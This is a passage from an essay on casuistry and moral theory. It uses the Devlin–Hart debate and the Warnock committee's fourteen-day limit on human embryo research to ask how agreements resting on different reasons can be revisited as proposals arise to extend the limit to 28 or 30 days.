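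Critics of casuistry say it can only repeat the norms a community already has, because people usually find a verdict clear when everyone around them accepts it. A casuist in 1950 might have taken as his paradigm the case of a kind doctor who lets a frightened woman believe she has an ulcer. Every similar patient would then have been told the same story. Arras's account of justification seems open to this charge, because he would ask how well a decision fits the judgments and values "already embedded in the web of our collective moral life".

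Casuists can reply that any community has many settled cases, and that some of them count against its customs. In 1950, for example, most people would already have said that a lawyer must not hide from a client that she is about to lose her house. Someone could have asked why a doctor may hide from a patient that she is dying. To defend the custom, a doctor would have had to point to a relevant difference, perhaps that bad news makes sick people worse, and others could have checked whether it does.

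Something similar happened in medical research. In 1966 the American anaesthetist Henry Beecher described twenty-two studies in which, he argued, respectable researchers had put patients at risk, often without their knowledge. He did not need a moral theory to make his point, because his readers already believed that doctors must not use people in this way, and had condemned the Nazi doctors for it nearly twenty years earlier. But the delay also supports the critics of casuistry, because it suggests that a community can have a clear paradigm for decades before anyone applies it to the community's own behaviour.

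Theory fared better than common feeling in the British debate over whether sex between consenting men should be a crime, described in *Moral Thinking and Government Policy* (Warnock, 1985). The judge Patrick Devlin argued that if many ordinary people felt disgust at a practice, their feeling was society's morality, and the law should enforce it to stop society from falling apart. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied on broadly utilitarian grounds, asking whether the practice did any harm and whether a ban would do more. Parliament legalized such acts in England and Wales in 1967.

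As in Bentham's day, comparing homosexuality with other condemned practices would have changed few minds, but Hart gave people a reason to distrust their disgust. A general principle is useful for this because it can discredit many shared judgments at once. But Hart's principle about harm, like Singer's about famine, is far from a full moral theory, and Sidgwick's example shows that a theorist may end up defending the custom. Neither method clearly has the better record. Theory seems to help most when a community misjudges the cases it considers clear, while comparing cases is more likely to persuade people who would never accept the theory.

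The philosopher Mary Warnock discussed Hart and Devlin because she had just chaired a government committee that faced a similar choice about surrogacy. The committee recommended criminalizing commercial surrogacy agencies, although she doubted that anyone could work out the harms and benefits. She called the recommendation "a moral judgment based on sentiment" and cited a magazine questionnaire in which over 90 per cent of readers opposed such agencies. She admitted that it was hard to answer people who wanted a free market in surrogacy, except by saying that society did not want one. This answer is close to Devlin's position. But the committee did not recommend punishing surrogate mothers, partly because such a law would intrude on private life and be impossible to enforce.

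### The fourteen-day limit

The same committee had to decide whether scientists could experiment on human embryos. The government had set it up in 1982, four years after the birth of Louise Brown, and its members included doctors, lawyers, theologians and social scientists. According to Hammond-Browning's *Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence* (2015), nearly 300 organisations and individuals working in the field sent evidence, along with 695 members of the public. In 1984 the committee recommended allowing licensed scientists to study embryos, and even create them for research, but not to keep them alive for more than fourteen days after fertilisation.

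Seven of the sixteen members dissented from some part of this. Three opposed all research on embryos, because they thought it wrong to create something that could become a person and then destroy it. Four others accepted research on embryos left over from fertility treatment but opposed creating embryos for research.

Warnock wrote that there was no point in recommending a law that could never get through Parliament. At first it looked as if hers could not. In February 1985 MPs voted 238 to 66 for a bill that would have banned experiments on embryos, though it never became law. But in 1990 Parliament put the fourteen-day limit into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act. Hammond-Browning attributes this change to scientists, who presented a united front while the religious opposition became increasingly divided. The agreement behind the limit was therefore partly the result of a successful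 campaign.

People accepted the limit for several reasons. Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025), a briefing from an independent British body, lists two that the committee gave. One was that an embryo that young cannot feel pain. The other concerned the primitive streak, a line of cells that appears at around fourteen days. Until then an embryo can still split into twins, so many people think it is not yet one definite individual. The law requires scientists to stop when the streak appears or at fourteen days, whichever comes first, so the Council observed in 2017 that "primitive streak rule" would be a more accurate name. The committee did not claim that an embryo acquires moral status on day fourteen.

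Other people liked the limit mainly because it was clear and the regulator could enforce it. Benjamin regards it as a compromise in which people who wanted no research and people who wanted a great deal each got part of what they wanted, and he thinks it would be hard for anyone to reasonably reject. This seems too generous. In 1984 nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than about six days, so the scientists gave up nothing they were able to do. Those who thought an embryo had the same status as an adult got a ban only on experiments that were already impossible, so it is not surprising that three members of the committee rejected the bargain.

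### What each reason implies about day 28

In 2016, teams at the University of Cambridge and Rockefeller University in New York kept human embryos alive for about two weeks before destroying them. The limit now prevented research that scientists could probably do, and some of them began to ask for a longer one, often of twenty-eight days. Researchers can study tissue donated after miscarriages and abortions from about that age, but they know little about the two weeks before. People who had supported the same law since 1990 now had reason to disagree.

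| Reason for accepting fourteen days | What it suggests about twenty-eight days |
|---|---|
| All embryo research is wrong, but a limit is better than none | Refuse |
| The embryo is not yet one definite individual | Refuse, because it has passed that point |
| The embryo cannot feel pain | Accept, because it almost certainly still cannot |
| The embryo matters a little, and more as it develops | Accept only if the research is valuable enough |
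| The soul arrives at forty days or later | Perhaps accept |
| The limit costs scientists nothing | Accept, because now it does |
| A clear line reassures the public | Accept another clear line, unless moving it would damage trust |

Extending the limit further would divide people differently. Many Jewish and Islamic scholars think the soul arrives at forty days at the earliest, so some of them could accept a limit of twenty-eight days but not one of forty-two. Someone who cares only about pain could accept both. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics cautions that believing the soul arrives later does not mean endorsing all research before forty days, because some of these scholars also hold that an embryo has sanctity before it has a soul.

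The proposals have increasingly come from official bodies. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research recommended that reviewers consider longer studies case by case. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a limit of twenty-eight days in 2023, according to the law firm Bristows' *Human embryo research*. Britain's regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, did the same in 2024. Its chief executive said the research might identify problems in early pregnancy and explain how congenital diseases begin, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*.

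On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommended allowing research on human embryos for up to thirty days. Scientists would have to justify a specific limit for each project that went beyond fourteen days, and the regulator would enforce it. The council chose thirty days partly so that scientists could watch the closing of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. People who supported the fourteen-day limit because it stopped research safely before a nervous system began to form may see this as a reason to reject the extension. The fourteen-day limit still applies in Britain unless Parliament amends the law.

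The public may be more willing to extend the limit than this range of reasons suggests. In a 2017 poll of 1,740 people in Britain, 48 per cent favoured extending it to twenty-eight days, 19 per cent wanted to keep it, 10 per cent wanted to ban embryo research and 23 per cent did not know. Among those with an opinion, about 62 per cent favoured the extension. But the figures do not show people's reasons, so they are a poor guide to how many of the same people would accept a further extension.

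Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics at the University of Oslo, doubts that the limit was ever a moral constraint. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, a collection of comments for journalists, she suggests that it was only "a pragmatic symbol of what the public would accept". She also objects that the public has heard about the benefits of longer research from scientists, who stand to gain most from it and have exaggerated such benefits before. The history of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics gives her some support. In 2017 the council saw no significant grounds for expecting rapid progress from longer studies. In a June 2026 briefing it said it did not aim to advocate any particular outcome, but six months later it recommended an extension.

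Smajdor may be right about the years before 2016, when the limit had no practical effect. Since then, scientists have probably been able to keep embryos alive past it, but the law has stopped them. An agreement with no common justification has therefore lasted for ten years after it began to restrict one side, although that side has spent much of the time trying to change it.

### Drawing the line again

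A defender of incompletely theorized agreements can say that they were never meant to be permanent. When circumstances change, people can renegotiate and may agree on a new rule for a different mix of reasons. Some writers describe the fourteen-day limit as a fence where society stops to look around before deciding whether to go further. On this view, the council's review, which included a citizens' summit of 110 people, is an example of such an agreement working as it should. Project-by-project limits would also let the regulator consider each study separately, much as a casuist would.

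Opponents of embryo research may see extending the fourteen-day limit as a slippery slope. If society extends the limit whenever scientists become able to exceed it, the limit never prevents any research they are able to do. Someone who reluctantly accepted fourteen days in 1990 as a fair compromise could also complain that the other side kept its gains and then reopened the bargain. The three dissenters had made no bargain, and no Parliament can bind a later one, but the complaint is still reasonable. People who expect the other side to reopen a compromise as soon as it becomes inconvenient will be less willing to make one.

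The other reply is that a shared theory would also have needed reinterpreting. If every member of Warnock's committee had been a utilitarian, they would still have had to estimate in 2026 how many miscarriages the research might prevent, how much it would upset people who object to it, and whether scientists could learn as much from embryo models, which they grow from stem cells to imitate parts of an embryo's development. The members could easily have disagreed, since some might believe the scientists' predictions and others might share Smajdor's suspicions.

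A committee whose members all believed that moral status begins with a definite individual would seem to have an easier task, since twenty-eight days is plainly too late, but they would also have trouble with embryo models. They would have to decide whether a model that developed something like a primitive streak was an individual, a question nobody had needed to consider in 1984. Like Beauchamp and Childress's principles, their theory would have to be made more precise before they could apply it.

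Even so, people who share a reason know what they need to find out. If everyone had accepted the fourteen-day limit because an embryo cannot feel pain, a reviewer could ask scientists when pain becomes possible and recommend a new limit on that basis. When people have accepted a rule for different reasons, a reviewer has to ask them all again, or at least know their reasons. This is now difficult for the fourteen-day limit. Hammond-Browning found that the committee's report does not make clear how much weight it gave to any particular submission. The House of Commons Library held the organisations' evidence, but when she went back to look at it in 2014, most of it was missing.
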